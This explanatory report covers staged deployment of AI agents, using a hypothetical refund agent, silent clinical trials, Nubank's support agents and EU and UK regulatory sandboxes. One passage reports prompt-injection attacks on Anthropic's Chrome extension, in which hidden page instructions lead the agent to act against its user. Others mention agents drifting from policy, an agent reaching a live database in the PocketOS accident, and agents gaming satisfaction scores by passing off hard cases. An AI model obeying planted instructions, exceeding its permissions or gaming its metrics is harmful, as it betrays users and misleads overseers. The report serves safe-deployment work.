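A change to an agent's instructions can break something unrelated. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-meant additions to prompts improved some skills and worsened others, and that adherence to a required data format was among the skills affected. The shop should therefore run sandbox tests automatically whenever a developer changes anything. With 16 runs at a time and two minutes per run, 50 important scenarios take eight minutes, which is quick enough to test every edit. The full set of 1,000 can run overnight.

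For the replay step, the shop can reuse its setup for comparing 300 past requests with invented ones, but past requests can't include a product that went on sale yesterday.

### Shadow mode and silent trials

In shadow mode, staff still answer every customer and pay every refund. The agent's lookup tools read live orders, but its refund and email tools still call stubs. As in a replay, the agent must see each order as it stood when the request arrived. Staff should not see the agent's answers, or they may copy them.

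At 5,000 requests a day, shadow mode has a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests within about 14 hours. Running the agent would cost $1,900 a day at the 2024 price of $0.38 per conversation. Software can compare the amounts the agent would have paid with those staff paid. If they differed in 8% of cases, staff would have 400 cases a day to read, which would take 33 hours at five minutes each. Staff could instead read a random sample, plus every case in which the agent would have paid much more than they did.

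In a silent trial, medical researchers run a model on current patients while doctors treat them as usual, without seeing its predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The trial included 150 patients from August to December 2020. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from its training data, but in the silent trial it classed every kidney as obstructed and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

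The main cause was a difference in file format, although the new patients were also younger. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients. The refund agent could have a similar fault if its sandbox emails were plain text while real ones contained long quoted replies and company logos.

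In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language-model agents that finds side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. On 263 old notes, it detected current side effects with an F₁ score of 0.92 (the maximum is 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score). They then ran it silently for three months on 884 new notes, where it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The scores from the silent run also covered the cause and certainty of each side effect, which may explain part of the drop.

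The third phase measured how people work with the system, which a silent trial cannot do. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes with and without its help, and the median time per note fell from 428 seconds without it to 242 seconds with it.

Shadow mode can also reveal faults in actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of agents that control physical machines, found faults that sandbox tests had missed. These averaged eight cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drifting from policy in each repetition of the experiment. The sandbox caught none of the retry faults, which appeared only with live timing. A shop might find some similar faults earlier by adding timeouts to its payment stub.

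Silent trials have no agreed standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. The shop therefore has to choose and justify its own pass mark.

Shadow mode will not show how customers respond to the agent, however long it runs, so the next step has to be to send the agent's answers to customers.

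### Approval, then a small share

At first, the agent only drafts an email and proposes a refund for each request, and a member of staff decides whether to send the email and issue the refund. At two minutes per case, reviewing 500 requests a day would take about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for two people. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 167 hours, so the shop should send only part of its traffic to the agent at this stage.

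A high approval rate does not show that the proposals are good. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that close agreement between a model and its users may reflect overreliance. To check for this, the shop can plant 20 wrong proposals a week and use software to block them even if someone approves them. If staff approve five of the 20, they are probably missing about a quarter of similar real errors, and the shop is not ready to rely on their review.

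After that, the agent can handle a few requests alone. The table assumes one refund per request and a 1-in-1,000 failure that strikes independently.

| Share of requests | Requests a day | Most it could pay in a day, $200 cap | Most it could pay in a day, $20 cap | Days for a 95% chance of meeting the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 60 |
| 5% | 250 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 12 |
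| 10% | 500 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 6 |
| 100% | 5,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Less than 1 |

Every row needs about 3,000 requests. A smaller share spreads them over more days, which limits the damage only if somebody checks the results each day. If nobody checked the results for 60 days, a 1% release with a $200 cap could lose up to $600,000.

The $20 cap reduces the possible loss but makes the test less informative. A customer returning a $60 kettle would go to a member of staff, so two months under this cap would provide little evidence about how the agent handles larger refunds. The shop could let the agent pay up to $20 on its own and require approval for anything above that. It should raise the cap and the share at different times, so it can tell which change caused a problem.

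*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the shop, that means between 250 and 1,000 requests, with a 22% to 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests. The trial is long enough to catch crashes and common errors but too short to reliably catch rare wrong payments.

The shop should compare the agent with staff who handle similar requests in the same weeks, because the mix of requests changes with the seasons. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that small-share releases are standard for ordinary software but that few researchers have formally studied them for models whose inputs are changing. Software should assign customers to the agent or to staff at random and keep each customer in the same group, because otherwise a fraudster could resubmit a request until it reached the agent.

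The closest published case to the refund agent comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of the bank's customer-support agents. Nubank released a new version to customers only if it did at least as well as the current one on real or simulated conversations, and then compared the two in live trials. For questions about card delivery, the share of cases resolved without a person was 29 percentage points higher with the new agent than with earlier versions. Its customer-satisfaction score rose by 37 points but was still 10 points below that of human experts.

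The researchers work at Nubank, and the comparison was with the bank's earlier AI agents. They also warn that an agent can improve its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to people. The shop should therefore report how many cases its agent hands over and include their outcomes.

### A browser agent's release in three stages

Anthropic's release of a Claude extension for Chrome shows how much a staged release depends on the tests between stages. The extension can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using its user's logins, so hidden instructions on a web page can make it act against the user. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot with 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Users chose which sites Claude could visit and confirmed high-risk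 actions, and Anthropic blocked financial sites.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection was a good idea. He acknowledged that the figure came from an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. Anthropic defended the release by arguing that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing.

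In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. In a new test, an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, compared with 10.7% against the older Sonnet 4 with the previous safeguards.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the release now covered every paid plan and that users no longer had to approve each action. Instead, a classifier blocks actions that don't match the user's request. By then, professional red teamers had supplied stronger attacks, which succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The test settings had changed too, but the earlier 1.4% figure had clearly depended on the strength of the attacks. With the new safeguards, no attack succeeded against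 Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These results may prove as optimistic as the 1.4% once attackers improve.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, and its three announcements do not give the number of users who suffered a real attack. The shop should publish real-world results from its own trial, since customers would learn more from a record of wrong refunds than from another laboratory score.

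### Sandbox features that should stay

Some sandbox controls are just as useful after launch. Coding agents are the best-documented example, because developers already use them on valuable files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists isolation, permissions and approval gates among the components of such a product. A typical agent finishes its work by opening a pull request, which shows other developers every changed line before they accept the changes.

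| Feature | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Commands run in a restricted workspace | No shell; a separate machine opens attachments |
| Narrow permissions | A short-lived key for one project | A key that can refund only the card that paid |
| Preview | A pull request | A draft showing the order, sum and reason |
| Spending limits | Caps on model fees and cloud services | Caps per refund, per order and per day |
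| Delay or reversal | Earlier versions of every file | A wait of several hours before money leaves |
| Off switch | Stop the agent and revoke its keys | Block its payment key and send requests to staff |

In the PocketOS accident, these controls covered only part of what the agent could reach. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting permissions by tool, resource and time, which would have kept the agent away from the live database.

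Delaying the refund agent's payments does little harm because customers already expect to wait for a refund. If the shop sent the agent's refunds at six in the evening, one person could read a list of 50 beforehand. At 5,000 requests a day, that person could read only the unusual ones.

Live tools also need protection against repeated calls. Models often retry after an unclear result, so Gupta and colleagues require that an agent be able to call every action tool twice without causing a second effect. The shop can attach a reference number to each intended refund. If the payment service times out and the agent tries again with the same number, the service returns the first result and doesn't issue a second refund.

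The off switch needs a fallback. For the shop, that means enough trained staff to take over the agent's requests. When someone restarts the agent, it should not simply resume its old queue. Singh and colleagues want tests to confirm that a recovering system cannot regain unsafe authority without anyone noticing.

Automatic checks can reduce users' privacy. The check in Claude's browser extension can access the user's latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. The refund agent's monitor should keep only the data a reviewer needs.

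### Actions that nobody can undo

Restoring the previous version of an agent does not undo what the new version did outside. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore recommends planning compensating actions, such as charging back a duplicate payment. For some actions, no such remedy exists:

- Sending personal data to the wrong person.
- Telling a customer that the shop suspects her of fraud.
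- Deleting records that have no separate backup.
- Sending money to an account from which the shop cannot recover it.
- Publishing a message or filing a report with the police.

Software or a person should check these actions before they happen. The refund agent doesn't need to delete records or publish anything, so it should have no tool for either. Accusations of fraud and refunds to a different card should go to staff. Having staff approve every email would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, so the shop can let it send routine messages from a template, with ordinary code filling in the address, sum and date from the order. Staff can approve any other emails.

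### Failures, changes and complaints

When the live agent makes a mistake, the team should rebuild the case in the sandbox with an invented customer. It should first confirm that the faulty version fails the new case, since otherwise the case does not reproduce the mistake. The developers then repair the agent, check that it passes, and add a few variations to make sure the repair works for other wordings. The team keeps the case in its automatic tests. Anthropic similarly adds each new successful attack to a library for training models and safeguards.

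Evidence gathered before a change may no longer apply. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that a team should consider revalidating the system after any change to models, prompts, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions. Every change to the refund agent should go through the sandbox tests, and the table suggests what else to repeat.

| Change | Example | What to retest | Live step to return to |
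|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the version | Everything, including hostile emails | Shadow mode |
| Prompt | The shop rewrites its rule on gifts | All scenarios and a replay | A small share |
| Tool | The payment service changes its error codes | The stub against the real service; timeouts and retries | Human approval |
| Data | The shop starts selling furniture | New scenarios and recent requests of that kind | Shadow mode, for those requests |
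| Permission | The cap rises from $20 to $200 | Fraud, split refunds and the cap itself | Human approval above $20 |

The provider's changes are the easiest to miss because nobody at the shop makes them. The shop should request a fixed model version and rerun a few scenarios every day in case something changes anyway. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration if the shop needs to return to an earlier version. Restoring only the old model would leave it running with new instructions, a combination nobody had tested.

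Any change during the small-share step also restarts the 60 days, so a shop that edited the AI's instructions every two weeks would never finish. The shop can combine minor edits into one update and enforce the most important rules in the payment software, where new instructions cannot weaken them.

Complaints reveal some faults that monitors miss. Every email from the agent should include a way to reach a person, and that route must work even when the agent is off. The shop should accept reports by phone as well as email, and from people who are not customers, such as a courier whom the agent blamed for a lost parcel. A named employee should reply within a working day, link the report to the agent's records and later tell the person what changed. Customers rarely complain about refunds that are too large, so the shop also needs to audit a random sample of refunds.

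### The objection that this experiments on the public

Customers who reach the agent in a 1% release did not ask to test it. They bear its mistakes so that later customers get better service. A full launch would expose a hundred times as many people, but defending the small release on that basis assumes that the shop should launch the agent at all, when it could continue to use staff.

The objection that a staged release is an experiment is correct. In medicine, even research that leaves treatment unchanged usually needs outside review. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent studies typically qualify for faster ethics review but must still check for bias between groups. Kwong and colleagues surveyed patients' families during their silent trial and found that the families did not know enough about how the model would affect care.

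Asking for volunteers partly answers the objection. Anthropic's pilot users joined a waiting list, but the people whose emails Claude read for those users had not volunteered. Volunteers are also likely to be more comfortable with AI than other customers, so the shop would learn less about customers who struggle with it.

A spending cap protects the shop better than it protects customers. If the agent wrongly refused 2% of 50 daily requests, one customer a day would lose money she was owed, however low the cap. The shop should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system and let them choose a person without waiting longer. It should review every refusal during the trial, correct mistakes at its own expense and never reclaim an overpayment that the agent caused. Staff should handle requests from anyone who mentions hardship.

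On those terms, a small trial of refunds seems fair, because any harm to a customer would be small and the shop could repair it. Without notice or a human alternative, the objection holds. It is also much stronger for systems that could cause serious injury or empty a bank account, because limiting a release to 1% of users doesn't reduce the harm to anyone in that 1%.

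## Supervised testing under a regulator

When a trial could seriously harm someone, the company that hopes to sell the system should not set the terms alone. In a regulatory sandbox, the company and a public authority agree on who may take part in a test, how long it will last and what conditions apply, and the authority can stop the test. Because the test may affect real people, the sandbox's boundary is largely a written agreement, but the company still has to build the technical controls that the agreement requires.

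### From finance to AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 because many new financial products did not fit rules written for banks, and a start-up could spend its money on a full licence before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. The FCA let selected firms serve a limited number of real customers for a limited time, if necessary with a restricted licence or a waiver of an FCA rule. Financial regulators around the world copied the idea, and most later schemes follow the FCA's model.

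These schemes helped firms deal with rules older than their products. The EU instead built sandboxes into a new law written for AI. A company that enters one mostly wants to learn what that law requires of its product.

American proposals and laws are closer to the FCA's waivers. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. Utah and Texas have passed laws that offer relief from some state rules. A waiver lifts a rule during the test, whereas the EU keeps the rule in force but doesn't fine companies that break it if they meet certain conditions.

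### What a company gets in an EU sandbox

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Under the amended text in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* on ai-act-law.eu, the company and the authority agree on a plan for testing a product for a limited time before its release. The plan may include supervised tests in real-world conditions. If the tests reveal a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it, and the authority can suspend or end the tests if the risk can't be reduced.

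The company remains liable for any damage to third parties. If the shop tested its refund agent in a sandbox and the agent sent one customer's address to another, the shop would still owe the first customer whatever compensation ordinary law provides.

Authorities cannot, however, fine a company for breaking the AI Act during the test if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. For other laws, this protection depends on which authorities took part. The shop could count on avoiding a data-protection fine only if the data-protection authority had actively supervised the agent and given guidance on the law.

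Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons learned. The company can later use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The bodies that check compliance must take the report "positively into account", but they still have to do the check. The public can read the report only if both the company and the authority agree.

Articles 58 and 59 cover entry and data. Authorities must use fair and transparent entry criteria and answer applicants within three months, according to Blue Note Logic's *Article 58 Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. Small firms pay only exceptional costs, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

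Springlex's *Article 59 Further processing of personal data for developing certain AI systems* explains that companies may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that safeguard a substantial public interest, such as public health. A hospital's old scans could help test a system that detects cancer. The shop could not reuse its order records under this article, because paying refunds is not a public interest of that kind.

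### Tests on people outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on people without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a version used to decide which customers could pay in instalments probably would.

The company must first send a test plan to the authority that supervises products on the market. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An understaffed authority could therefore let a test begin without reading the plan. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. *Article 60* also requires the company to protect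 participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.

Participants must give informed consent before the test. The company must tell them the aims of the test, any inconvenience it may cause and how long it should last, as Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* describes. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible.

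Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A bank could test a system that refuses loans, for example, as long as its staff could overturn a refusal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added Article 60a, which lets countries allow similar tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions but omits the one about reversing decisions, presumably because a car's movements in traffic can't be undone. Countries must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety in these tests.

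### Deadlines and available places

The Omnibus also gave countries another year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. According to the European Parliament, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a country opened its sandbox on the deadline and took three months to answer applications, a company that applied immediately would have only one month in the sandbox before the duties for stand-alone systems applied.

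Few countries were ready for the original deadline. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's researchers, reports that in August 2025 only Spain had an operating sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Companies can look for newer sandboxes on a public list that the EU's AI Office must maintain.

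The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox. It would cover systems whose developer made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A shop that built its refund agent on another company's model would normally apply to a national sandbox.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The most detailed published results come from the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the pilot accepted four of 36 applicants. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the next round, which accepted seven of 51. The table compares that round with the two routes under EU law.

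| | AI Airlock, phase 2 | EU national sandbox | EU test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Three-week application window, then interviews | Fair and transparent criteria; an answer within three months | An approved plan |
| Duration | About five months of testing and one of analysis | A limited time, set in the plan | Six months, with a possible six more |
| Cost | Public funding for the programme; firms do their own testing | Free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs | The company funds its own test |
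| Participants | Seven health products, of which four took part only in workshops | In Spain, 12 high-risk systems | People who have given informed consent |
| Published findings | Programme, workshop and case-study reports | Annual reports; exit reports only by agreement | An entry in an EU database, public only if the company agrees |

Two other schemes focus more on technical testing. The FCA's AI Live Testing, which began in 2025, supports financial firms whose AI systems are nearly ready for customers. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that use AI with specialist testing firms.

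TORTUS, a tool from Tortus AI that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, was one of the three products that the Airlock tested beyond workshops. A tool that only records what people said may face lighter rules than one that influences a diagnosis. The company and the MHRA wanted to know at what point TORTUS would start to influence diagnoses, and whether safeguards could prevent that.

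The company tested two safeguards in a controlled setting and then in shadow mode. The Shell, which removes statements the model has made up, worked consistently in both. The Context Guardrail is meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. In the controlled test, it significantly reduced the amount of material outside the tool's purpose. In shadow mode it had no significant effect, because real users were not trying to manipulate the system. The guardrail may still be useful against an attack, but the controlled test greatly overstated its effect in ordinary use.

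The MHRA also reports that TORTUS went beyond its purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. If the Context Guardrail made no difference, either another control caused this drop or the two results measured different things.

TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in the real-world test, so about one in 90 of the items counted was wrong. Workshop participants worried that doctors who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for them. Some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100 for automatic transcription, but clinicians pointed out that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. One proposal was to judge errors by severity as well as frequency.

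The Airlock's "real-world" tests used old or synthetic data and were separate from patients' care, so they were safer than the FCA's original trials but could not show how the tools affected patients. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, which presents the case studies as the companies' own views, the companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves. The results were therefore not independent, even though a regulator was involved.

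### Testing the claims for regulatory sandboxes

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists three benefits: regulators can make better policy, companies can develop products that comply with the law, and consumers get safer products. It cites support from the OECD and from a World Bank study of financial technology. The World Bank also warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

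The Airlock's results support the claim that regulators learn. Besides the TORTUS findings, a workshop on a weight-loss app from the company Numan suggested that features that are each low-risk could together turn a wellness product into a medical device. The MHRA concluded that companies should periodically review how features interact, because checking each new feature separately could miss their combined effect.

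The Airlock has so far had little of its promised effect on regulation. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated it, found that participants valued the discussions but most consistently asked for clearer guidance for the whole industry. The MHRA says its programme report is not formal guidance, but it has made turning the findings into guidance a priority for the third phase.

The evidence on access for small firms is mixed. Micro and small businesses submitted 76% of the applications to phase 2, which shows that they want this kind of help. But the Airlock accepted only 11 of 87 applications over its first two rounds. Participants also wanted less paperwork, which is a bigger burden for very small firms than for those with a compliance department.

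More places in the AI Airlock would cost more public money. According to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost*, the third phase has a budget of £3.6m over three years. If the Airlock accepted seven products a year, that would be about £171,000 per product. The MHRA could help more firms with the same money by publishing reusable test plans and worked examples.

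The claim that sandboxes bring products to market faster has the weakest support. Article 57 requires authorities to use exit reports to speed up later checks "to a reasonable extent", but this does not show that the reports will save time. Participation also takes months, and the Airlock's technical experts thought that 6 to 12 months of testing would be more appropriate than the time available. A useful study would compare how long accepted firms and similar rejected firms took to get approval, allowing for the possibility that the regulator had picked the firms most likely to succeed.

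*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as challenges for the EU's schemes. Companies may be reluctant to join because they have to show an unfinished product to an authority that keeps its enforcement powers, and they remain liable for damage. A company that already understands the rules may also see little reason to take part.

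Selection can also favour some companies over others. Those selected have months of access to the regulator, and their products shape its view of what the rules should say. The Airlock chose a varied group of products to investigate particular regulatory questions. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a good application could lose to one that fitted the group better. Industry representatives also sit on the Airlock's Governance Board, which approved the selection. To limit the advantage to participants, regulators can publish their selection criteria, exclude board members with an interest in the outcome, and share any general advice they give participants. In the EU, confidential exit reports make sharing that advice harder.

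People may also mistake participation for proof of safety. If a company asks, an EU authority must provide written proof of the activities the company successfully carried out in the sandbox. A customer who saw "successfully tested in a government sandbox" on a website might assume the authority had approved the product, even if the test covered an older version or only one of its functions. Any such statement should give the version tested, the test dates and the main risks the test didn't cover.

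### Who represents the people affected

Patient and public representatives joined the Airlock's workshops, and Woodnewton's evaluation covered patients' views. However, the MHRA's descriptions of the Governance Board and the expert committee list clinicians, officials, academics and industry, but no patient representatives. Woodnewton recommended involving patients and the public more in the next phase. A seat on the board would let patients help decide which products and questions the programme takes on, as well as raise concerns at workshops.

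Article 57 requires the authorities running a sandbox to involve data-protection authorities when a system processes personal data. The sandbox authorities may also involve others, but the article does not guarantee a place for consumer groups or trade unions. Under Article 61, people asked to take part in tests outside a sandbox can refuse, or leave later, and the company must tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. These individual rights don't give participants a say in the design of the test.

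The right to refuse is particularly weak at work. If an employer tests a system that assigns shifts, employees may agree because they fear that refusing will count against them. A union or works council could negotiate the terms before the employer asks anyone to consent, and the authority could require this before approving the plan. For a consumer product such as the refund agent, the authority could ask a consumer group to review the plan and the complaints, and let the group request a pause in the test.
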